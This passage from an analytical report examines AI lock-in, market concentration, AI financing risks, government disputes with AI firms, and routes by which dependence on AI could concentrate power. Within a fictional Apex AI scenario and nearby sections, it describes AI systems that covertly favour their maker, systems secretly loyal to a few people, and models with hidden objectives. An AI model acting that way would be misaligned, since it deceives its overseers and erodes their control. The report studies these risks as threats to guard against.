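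Schieferdecker bases the idea on research into cloud computing, where suppliers' own technical formats were a major cause of lock-in, and offers no measurements for agents. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, makes a comparison with Oracle. Its database worked with a standard language, but Oracle encouraged customers to add business rules in a language that worked only in its own products. Companies that later wanted to leave faced rewriting decades of code. Messer runs AI businesses and so has something to sell, but the comparison places the risk in the systems built around the model, where OpenAI's Denise Dresser saw an opportunity.

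Coding is also where customers have changed models fastest. Demirer and colleagues found that people using the same coding tool chose different models at the same time. A company with an independent tool can therefore keep its instructions and tests when it changes models, but a company that uses a model developer's own agent platform may not be able to. Agents could also weaken some older forms of lock-in, because they can rewrite software for another platform.

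Dependence on agents in general is harder to escape than dependence on one company's agents. Schieferdecker warns that agents may produce code faster than people can check it. After a few years of that, an insurer might have no employee who understands its claims program. The insurer could still hire another company's agents to maintain the program, but its staff could not go back to maintaining it by hand.

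The OECD expects security to add to the problem. As agents gain access to more of a company's systems, the company may have to buy AI and security products together, which would favour suppliers that sell both.

### Which customers can leave

Customers can switch only if there is another supplier. Akimitsu measures how concentrated each layer of the industry is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four equal firms score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

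On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, AI models score about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. Scores are much higher in the supply chain for AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the chips, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

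Customers can be locked in even when the score is low. Ten equal suppliers would score only 1,000 even if no customer could leave its supplier. The score for models is also based on OpenRouter, where switching is easiest. The OECD partly addresses this gap by listing the features of each layer that threaten competition. It lists switching costs for chips, cloud computing and applications, but not for models. The number of model developers offering the best quality at some price has risen from two to eight in three years.

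| What the customer buys | Concentration | What leaving involves | Can the customer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, paid for by use | About 1,150 | Adjusting instructions and testing a new model | Usually, within days or weeks |
| Assistants and agent platforms | No index | Moving documents, permissions, stored knowledge and habits | With difficulty, and more so each year |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Moving data and systems, and paying for any unused commitment | Slowly and at a high cost |
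| AI chips | At least 7,400, from the leading firm's 86% share | Rewriting software or designing new chips | Only the largest buyers |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | Finding capacity that hardly exists elsewhere | Not for years |
| Machines for the most advanced chips | 10,000 | No other maker exists | No |

Chip companies and cloud providers have the least choice of supplier, and they include several of the firms that critics accuse of trapping everyone else. They depend on TSMC and ASML, which did not reach their positions by selling chatbots to businesses. For an ordinary business, the ties that matter most are to its cloud provider and the software its staff use all day, and many of those ties are older than the AI boom. AI models are the newest part of the industry and the part where firms have most visibly rushed, but they are also the easiest for customers to replace. So far, that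 fits competitive pressure better than a successful plan to trap customers.

Akimitsu argues that for the most concentrated inputs, a halt in supply is a greater danger than a higher price, because many of them make up only a tiny part of a chip's cost. A company that has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is well protected if one of them raises its prices. But if TSMC's packaging plants stopped, all three would soon run short of new chips.

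## Whether dependence gives the firms power over governments

A government can come to need an AI company because its agencies use the company's products, or because too many lenders and shareholders would lose money if the company failed. The second reason can apply even when the company's product is easy to replace. If OpenAI went bankrupt, most customers could move to another model within weeks, but its lenders could not recover their money by switching.

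### The backstop remark of November 2025

By late 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, according to Storyboard18. On November 5 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that she would like the federal government to "backstop" the loans for this spending. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Tom Wheeler, 2025) quotes her as describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen".

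A loan guarantee is valuable to a company even if the government never pays out. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders might provide 60% of the money at 9% interest, so the company has to find the other $4 billion and pay $540 million a year in interest. With a guarantee, they might lend 80% at 5%. The company then has to find only $2 billion and pay $400 million a year in interest, while taxpayers bear the risk of default on an $8 billion loan.

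David Sacks, who then led AI policy at the White House, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later Altman posted that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). He added that "we should fail" if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, and that other companies would then serve its customers. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said on November 7 that the administration had no plans for a backstop. By then Friar had said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

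In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that OpenAI had asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, and to use a defence law to provide grants or loan guarantees. She suspected OpenAI of "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy so that officials would have no choice but to rescue it.

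Warren charges that firms are deliberately making governments dependent on them, but her letter cites no internal plan. A company that borrows heavily because investors are eager to lend becomes just as entangled as one that borrows in order to become entangled. The tax credit is also weak evidence, since it rewards a company for building and does not cover its losses if it fails. OpenAI's request for loan guarantees is better evidence for her charge, because it shows that the company wanted taxpayers to carry part of the risk. It does not show that OpenAI took the risk to make it impossible for the government to refuse.

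### Why it helps to seem too big to fail

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht doubts that OpenAI was mainly seeking a bailout. He thinks a bailed-out company might never regain the trust of investors and the public, and that OpenAI gains more from the impression that the government would step in.

The impression that the economy depends on AI developers helps them in Washington, where they need favourable decisions on copyright, building permits and electricity. An official who wants to withdraw that support has to consider whether this might crash the stock market. The impression also helps the developers raise money, because a lender who thinks a government rescue is likely will accept a lower interest rate. The company then gets part of the benefit of a government guarantee without the government having to grant one.

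According to Leicht, three things support the impression. The stock market had risen on hopes for AI, and President Trump takes political pride in a rising market. OpenAI had also signed deals with chipmakers, large corporations and foreign governments, all of which might lobby for its survival. And AI is becoming essential to the economy and the armed forces. Sacks had said that the country needed AI but not OpenAI in particular, but Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry would survive the collapse of a company whose name had become nearly synonymous with it.

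Share prices and deals depend little on whether anyone finds ChatGPT hard to give up. A company can increase both very quickly by announcing bigger data centres and signing more partners. The prospect of becoming too big to fail is therefore a motive for acceleration that the theory of switching costs leaves out, and it applies even to a developer whose customers leave every few months.

Leicht also gives three reasons why the impression may be wrong. Governments rescue companies for political or strategic reasons, not because their shares are valuable. American carmakers got help in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many voters in Michigan, and Lockheed got it in 1971 because the armed forces needed its factories. OpenAI employs few people, most of them in California, which is not a contested state. It could claim strategic importance, but a crash would make that claim harder to believe,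 since an essential company should have met its revenue forecasts.

His next reason is that most of the assets would survive. Many of the commitments were for unbuilt data centres, and other firms could use the existing chips. That is true, but the people who financed the machines could still lose money. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, told Axios that Nvidia's chips are collateral for billions of dollars of loans. If OpenAI stumbled, other firms would feel less pressure to buy chips, the collateral would lose value, and lenders would be left with bad loans. Singh thought up to half of the investment that was lifting American growth might stop.

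Leicht's last reason is that AI is unpopular, so a bailout would be too. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, want Democrats to use this unpopularity and argue that the party could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. Matthew Scherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, also argues that a bailout would be unpopular, and prepares policymakers to rebut the industry's arguments. Singh worried about contagion but did not believe the government would step in either. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

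In Leicht's view, Friar's remark harmed OpenAI because the company had benefited from an assumption that nobody had to defend, and she turned it into a proposal that officials had to reject. He therefore doubts that she was deliberately testing opinion.

### How exposed the financial system is

A year later, the sums were much larger. In November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to the Bank's estimates, reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the AI industry was borrowing more than the British government if chipmakers and data-centre operators are included.

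Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave similar figures in a speech on November 16 (summarised in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

| What the central bank counted | Estimate | Central bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bonds from the largest cloud companies in 2026 | Over $305 billion, about 8% of bonds from financially sound companies | Bank of England |
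| Those companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England |
| Recorded debt of the seven largest AI firms by the end of 2026 | Over $800 billion | Federal Reserve |
| AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations, at their maximum face value | Over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Shares that cloud and chip companies hold in AI developers and cloud start-ups | Over $100 billion | Federal Reserve |

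Off-balance-sheet obligations are promises that a company does not record as debt, such as long leases, energy contracts and guarantees. Some large firms guarantee the resale value of a smaller firm's chips. Suppose a start-up borrows $100 million against its chips, and a cloud company promises the lender that the chips will sell for at least $60 million. If the start-up defaults and the chips sell for $25 million, the cloud company pays the lender $35 million. Chip prices would probably fall everywhere at once, so a company with many such guarantees would have to honour them all during the same slump.

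Barr was nevertheless less worried about direct losses than about hedge funds, which had borrowed heavily and might have to sell quickly after a fall, pushing prices down further. Debt still paid for a limited part of the boom, and the largest banks had plenty of capital to absorb losses. The cloud companies' borrowing and investment had not yet passed the totals of the telecoms boom that began in 1995. In the Fed's latest survey of the people who advise it on such risks, 87% named AI as a salient risk, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

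Falling share prices soon provided a partial test. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 and ended the day about 12% below its October record. Dow Jones reported that companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week later that month, before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified some of these movements but that little of the damage had spread to other markets.

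No AI company appears to have asked for a rescue during the slump. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats on November 20 to rule out a rescue in advance, which suggests the group expected companies to ask for one. Four days later, Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported that President Trump had intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive and that the company's shares had risen sharply. Critics called the intervention the industry's first government bailout.

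That is a stretch, because helping an executive back into a job is not a promise to cover a company's losses or debts. But it does fit Leicht's point about the stock market. A president who cares about share prices has a reason to protect the firms that drive them, and Nvidia did not need to lock in any customers to benefit. So far, the industry has received presidential attention because of its size, but there is no known government backstop for it.

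### What a crash would do to the survivors

Refusing a rescue might not reduce the firms' power either. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the agency that regulates American telecoms, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The American railway boom ended in 1873 when the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that more than 100 railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed. It cites a Brookings projection that AI construction will be an even larger share of the economy than railway construction was. After another crash in 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many failed lines into a few large systems. Wheeler argued in his earlier essay for Brookings that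 railway executives learned to create scarcity by discriminating over who could use their lines, and that technology executives did the same a century later with data and computing power.

A crash can strengthen the survivors by lowering their costs. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre, goes bankrupt, and its creditors sell the building and chips for $3 billion. To recover that price over five years, the buyer has to earn $600 million a year, while a competitor that paid the full price has to earn $2 billion. The buyer can charge less and still make a profit. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably be the ones with enough cash to buy. Fortune (2026) notes that big technology firms long paid for much of the boom from profits, unlike the 19th-century railways.

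Earlier busts also often helped newcomers by leaving behind cheap tracks or cables. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI bust is unlikely to do the same. It predicts that the large cloud companies will either profit from AI or consolidate the industry after a crash. It mentions open-weight models as a possible exception, since they could outlive the companies that made them and give others something to build on.

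This would be the bad case in the two-period example, where the only remaining supplier can charge a customer as much as AI is worth to them. A firm could reach that position without planning to, but it might not get there. The cloud companies would suffer in the same crash, because they own shares in the developers and guarantee some of their loans. Cheap second-hand chips might also attract new companies.

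Governments have reasons to dislike both a bailout, which rewards the investors who took the risk, and a collapse that leaves fewer competitors. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose saving the companies without saving their shareholders. They would turn the research side into public laboratories overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the computing side like a water or power utility, with regulated charges. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would receive civil-service pay.

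Schneier and Sanders argue that the developers may never earn lasting profits, because models become outdated within months, the best ones are similar, and free alternatives are only a few months behind. That was more plausible in August 2026 than it is now, at least for Anthropic, whose published accounts show that its revenue far exceeds the cost of serving customers. The argument also weakens their claim that OpenAI would be "too valuable to let die", because the public would lose little from its closure if free models are nearly as good. Their better reason for that claim is that the companies employ very talented scientists and engineers, who keep improving the technology.

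Public ownership might also come before any crash. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own 50% of the leading AI companies. Ma (2026) reported that Sacks opposed the idea while Trump hinted that he liked it. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, noted that the administration had already bought stakes in more than 20 companies. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had spent six months warning other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026).

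A government stake could increase the firms' influence as well as the government's. If the public owned half of a company worth $800 billion, a safety rule that reduced its value by 5% would cost the public $20 billion. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspect that some companies seem willing to give up shares for this reason, expecting to gain more from favourable policy than they lose. Voting rights would strengthen the government, since with half the votes it could replace a chief executive who ignored it.

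### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 tested whether a government's need for a product gives its maker power. The US military used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, where few competing models had been allowed. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

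In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline and threatened either to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies, or to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict defence contractors' use of Claude. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other implied that Anthropic was a danger to it.

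If the military's dependence gave Anthropic leverage, that leverage should have been strong when the deadline expired on February 27, one day before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Anthropic kept both restrictions. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI said this agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the dispute may have been less about the two uses than about who would decide whether to allow them.

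The State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model within days, but the Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude. Its targeting system, Maven, reportedly still used Claude when the war began. Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept selling Claude to customers for work outside defence. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

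Neither side gave way in those weeks. The military's dependence on Anthropic's software delayed its departure but did not make it accept the company's terms. That dependence may have provoked the clash, because officials objected most strongly to a private company setting limits on software that military operations relied on. A government would also be unlikely to threaten a supplier with the Defense Production Act if it could do without that supplier.

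Anthropic could refuse largely because it did not depend on the Pentagon. The contract was worth at most about 1.2% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. The wider designation was more dangerous because it could have driven away defence contractors that also bought Claude for other work. The Pentagon could risk punishing Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to comply, or do without the best models.

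The case is weaker evidence about firms that are harder to replace. Federal offices rely on Microsoft's software and Amazon's cloud, and leaving either would take much longer than replacing a chatbot. The government has not had a comparable public dispute with either company, so it is unclear whether it would risk leaving one.

### The withdrawal of two models in June

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month said it created no licensing requirement, but in October Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

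Outsiders cannot easily tell what Anthropic conceded in return. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. But the government showed that it could take a commercial product away from its users, which is more power than most customers have over a supplier.

The customers' reaction is harder to see, but Anthropic's revenue gives a clue. The company took in slightly more from July to September than in the previous six months. Its growth slowed, but there was no sign that customers left in large numbers. The order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so customers could use its older ones or a competitor's. That made the withdrawal bearable for them and easier for the government to order.

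An order to shut down every Claude model, or a large cloud service, would have stopped systems that companies had spent months building, and many of them would have complained to Congress. Dependence might protect a supplier in that situation. It did not protect Anthropic in June, and the government seems to have wanted control over Anthropic's best models because they were important.

### Governments that want others to depend

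The US government also promotes dependence on American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications, backed by federal loans and guarantees. A country that buys a whole package from American companies would find it much harder to switch suppliers than one that rents a single model.

A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the aim of letting Nvidia again sell one of its weaker chips to China was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". No document from an AI company has shown such a clear wish to make a whole economy depend on an industry. But Lutnick spoke for a government, and his aim was to keep customers away from Chinese suppliers.

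Such a policy also gets around a problem with the broadest version of the critics' claim. A firm that paid to make the economy dependent on AI in general would share the benefit with its competitors, but a government doesn't mind whether Microsoft or Google makes the sale, as long as an American company does. The AI Now Institute thinks the firms encourage such policies by presenting AI as a race with China, so that any limit on the companies looks unpatriotic. It adds that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

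The US government demanded concessions from the firms it was helping. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from certain chips sold to China, and Trump later asked for 25% on sales of a more powerful chip. Nvidia had argued for access to China and got it, but on terms few other exporters face.

Foreign dependence on these companies also gives more power to the US government than to the companies, because the government can order them to stop supplying a customer. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package from Germany.

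Other countries are building their own alternatives. Schneier and Sanders list public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and public supercomputers that run AI models in Germany and Australia. Such projects make it easier to do without OpenAI or Anthropic, but most still need chips from Nvidia. Many governments, however, are becoming more dependent on such firms. Leicht notes that some rely on OpenAI's programme for countries to supply everything from software to data centres.

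The June withdrawal made American AI harder to recommend to foreign governments. A foreign ministry that had built a service on one of the two models would have lost it for 19 days because of a decision in Washington that it had no say in. The obvious precaution is to keep a second supplier, preferably one outside American control. Chinese developers offer many of the best open-weight models, which the Commerce Department cannot withdraw once a ministry has downloaded them onto its own servers.

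## From economic dependence to lasting concentration of power

Governments have so far been able to stand up to the AI companies whose products they use. Some researchers fear that this will change once AI does most of an economy's work, and that the change could be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can recover, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Its examples of existential risks include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

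### Five steps from a useful product to permanent power

The argument that dependence on AI could end this way has five steps, and most of them are still forecasts.

1. AI replaces much human labour. This is a forecast. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, nearly all US businesses still reported no effect on their total employment.
2. A few firms supply the AI. This is partly true today, since a handful of companies control chips and cloud computing, though many compete to supply models.
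3. Governments come to rely on those firms for revenue and advice. They already need the firms' technical knowledge, but reliance on their taxes is a forecast. In 2022, taxes on companies of every kind made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, according to Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*.
4. Citizens lose bargaining power because employers and governments no longer need their work. This too is a forecast, and American voters still seem to have some power over the industry. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, reported that even its biggest tycoons were holding back on political spending because it might hurt candidates more than it helped.
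5. The arrangement becomes too costly to undo. Many businesses already have this problem with their cloud provider or office software. For a whole country it is a forecast.

Small changes in confidence about each step make a large difference to how likely the whole chain is. If each of the five steps had a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about 8% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure would be about 33%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but even 8% would be alarming for an outcome that people could not reverse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho treats a similar outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but very bad, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

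### Why governments look after people they need

The step from lost jobs to lost power needs the most explanation, because people without jobs can still vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without human work.

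A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and police who will follow orders, and officials who apply the law with some discretion. All of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI generates the revenue, does the policing and drafts the court rulings, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens. Citizens might still vote, and might even be richer than today, while having less and less say over what the state does.

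Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could shift the problem from the economy to politics. People would keep their living standards, but citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it for money and lose one of their main sources of influence over the government.

They also describe how dependence could arrive before AI is good enough to justify it. Suppose students expect AI to do nearly all translation within five years, so few of them train as translators. If the AI then proves unreliable, companies will struggle to hire human translators.

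Drago and Laine trace the loss of power to where governments get their money. They compare AI to oil, which lets a government earn most of its income without a healthy or educated population. Suppose a training programme costs $5 billion and leads workers to pay $8 billion more in tax. A government that cares only about its budget will fund it. If AI takes over much of the work and the extra tax falls to $3 billion, the programme loses $2 billion, and the government will keep it only if voters insist on it or the government itself believes in it.

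The record of oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think a credible threat of revolt led several Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and shares the money widely, but it already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil.

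So the source of a government's money does not fully determine how it treats its people. This is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway and Oman are an incomplete test, because Norway still needs workers and soldiers and Oman's rulers had a revolt to fear. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken both protections, and they point out that a country cannot run out of AI as it can of oil.

Neither argument requires customers to be locked in to one supplier. If dozens of AI developers competed, businesses would get cheap AI, but competition would not help a translator whose work was now worth almost nothing. The gains might go to the businesses that use AI, or to their shareholders. The AI firms themselves could end up in control only if competition between them also failed, or if the government relied on one of them for something it could not get elsewhere.

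### Three routes to control

*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes by which a few people could come to make all the important decisions. Dependence plays a different role in each.

| Route | How a few people gain control | Must someone intend it? | What dependence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grabs | They use AI to take over an institution, for instance through military systems that are secretly loyal to them | Yes | It puts one supplier's systems inside the government and the armed forces |
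| Economic forces | AI firms pay most of the taxes, or one firm or country grows richer than all the others together | No | It makes the budget depend on a few firms |
| Interference with what people can know | They keep their work secret, manipulate opinion or supply biased AI advisers, or events simply move too fast to follow | Sometimes | It leaves people with nothing else to check the advice against |

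Power grabs are hard today because they usually need many willing helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and the leaders of a project that size have to persuade workers that the work is at least acceptable. A leader with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though these are so far crude and easy to detect.

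Judged by company revenue, the economic route to concentrated power is a long way off. Walmart had the largest revenue of any company when Hadshar wrote, equal to about 0.6% of world output. But employers spend roughly half of world output on human labour, so a firm that supplied most of the AI that replaced this labour could become far larger than any company so far.

Hadshar has the most doubts about the third route, interference with public understanding. In *New 80k problem profile*, she reports finding surprisingly little analysis of how anyone would do this or how to stop it. She suspects that such interference could have an early point of no return, because people who cannot tell what is happening will not resist the other two routes either. She adds that people who study the subject disagree about whether to worry more about deliberate seizures of power or about economic forces.

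### The invented case of Apex AI

The 80,000 Hours profile uses a fictional American company, Apex AI, to show how the routes might combine. In 2029 Apex builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its models begin to improve very quickly. Rivals, including Chinese ones, are only months behind. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

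By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models produced for the council predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the president's proposal quietly fails. The council's systems all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced models cannot detect. Most of the AI advisers that citizens consult about the merger are also Apex or Paradox models, and they defend it.

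By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but have no need to, because their systems already shape nearly every decision.

In this story, Apex gets its lead from a research breakthrough, not from economic dependence, and would have it even if no business had ever bought its products. Dependence starts to matter in 2032, when the government needs the companies' taxes and has no independent way to check their forecasts. If the president had economists who could test the prediction with other tools, the biased advice would be only one of several opinions the president heard.

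The merger also shows a limit to using several suppliers. A citizen could consult both Apex and Paradox and get the same answer, because both companies would gain from merging. A second supplier protects a customer against a price rise, but helps less when the question is whether the suppliers themselves have too much power.

The story assumes that nobody finds the bias for years, that the government entrusts all its systems to one company, and that rivals never catch up. The story helps explain the argument but does not make it more likely to be true.

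### What deliberate acceleration would add

Most of this could happen without a plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives are enough, because companies oppose rules that would cut their profits and states compete to develop AI first. The danger would therefore remain even if no firm ever wanted a dependent economy, and a memo showing that one did would not prove that citizens will lose their power.

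Deliberate acceleration could make lasting concentration of power more likely by giving governments less time to respond. Suppose a government needs eight years to notice a problem, pass a law and train inspectors. If businesses take 15 years to hand most of their work to AI, the inspectors start about halfway through, when many firms still employ people who remember the old methods. If businesses take only six years, the inspectors start two years after that shift. Competition can shorten the period just as much as a plan can, so deliberate acceleration matters only to the extent that it speeds up adoption beyond the already fast pace set by competition.

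The other difference is how firms respond to attempts to correct the problem. A firm that wants hospitals to depend on it has a strong reason to oppose a rule requiring every hospital to be able to work without AI for a week, because the rule would preserve the alternative the firm hopes will disappear. It would probably oppose most strongly those precautions that are cheap to keep now but expensive to restore later, such as trained staff or a second supplier.

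Wanting customers who cannot leave is very different from wanting to rule a country. But an executive who made a government dependent on their firm purely for profit would eventually pass that leverage to a successor, who might use it for something else. Officials could also take control of it, as they do in the Apex story when the government puts all AI development under one council.

### When an unsafe system is hard to switch off

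Dependence can be dangerous even if everybody involved means well, because the AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend, which Grey and Segerie call misalignment. The most basic precaution is to switch such a system off, but this is more disruptive when the economy depends on it.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a model running a country's payment system has a flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage. If banks can return to their old system for $50 million, shutting the model down is worthwhile if the chance of damage exceeds 0.5%. If the old system no longer exists and shutting the model down would cost $2 billion, the chance has to exceed 20%. With a 10% chance of damage, the regulator would shut the model down in the first case and leave it running in the second, even though the flaw is equally dangerous.

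Evidence about an AI system's safety may also be harder to judge. People who stop doing a task gradually lose the ability to do it, which Grey and Segerie call enfeeblement. An agency whose experienced staff have left may have to use another AI system to check whether the first is safe. If both come from the same developer, they may share the same flaws.

Shutting down AI models is still quite easy. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that Anthropic disabled its two most capable models for every customer within hours of the US government's order in June 2026. But an order covering every model with a similar flaw would have been much harder on customers.

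Trained staff and a procedure that works without AI would help even then, but they cost money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. A manager under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop them, whether or not an AI company encourages it.

### Slow organisations

Some well-informed critics dispute the forecast that AI will replace most labour soon enough to overwhelm institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials that take years. Two of them had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*,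 where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This matters for the Apex story because it begins with AI that can do research as well as people. Kapoor and colleagues expect to repeat the test as models improve.

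An older survey of AI researchers, cited by 80,000 Hours, fits this view. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of all jobs being fully automated only by 2116. Many respondents evidently expected a long delay between AI being able to do work and employers using it for that work, though the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap.

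Slow adoption would give governments time to respond, which weakens the argument considerably, but whatever slows adoption would also slow any attempt to reverse it. A hospital that spends ten years reorganising its wards and training around AI might need another ten to undo the changes. Slow change makes a sudden loss of control less likely, but it offers less reassurance about dependence that builds up over a generation.

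Kapoor and colleagues think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also think the most neglected defence against AI's dangers is resilience, society's ability to cope when something goes wrong. A hospital that can work for a week without AI has some of this resilience.

### Open models, governments and public resistance

Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, no developer could force concessions from a government simply by owning the best model. The profile for 80,000 Hours accepts that power could stay spread out, for reasons including continued competition, a low ceiling on what AI can do, and weak gains from using AI to improve AI.

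Companies already use some AI models internally without releasing them. If the gap between these and public models widened, the public would have good AI, but it would be well behind what the firms had. If an open-weight model turns out to be unsafe, nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

Governments can also tax AI firms, break them up or order them to withdraw a product. These powers are a strong reason to doubt that companies will overpower the state, at least while officials can enforce such orders without the companies' help. They give less assurance that citizens will keep their power, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may leave the state stronger than ever while reducing its need for ordinary people. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

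In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader objection to such scenarios, in which each loss of human influence makes the next more likely and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they ignore how people form movements, change their minds and act on what they expect to happen. On this view, conflict over AI could begin well before it has replaced most workers.

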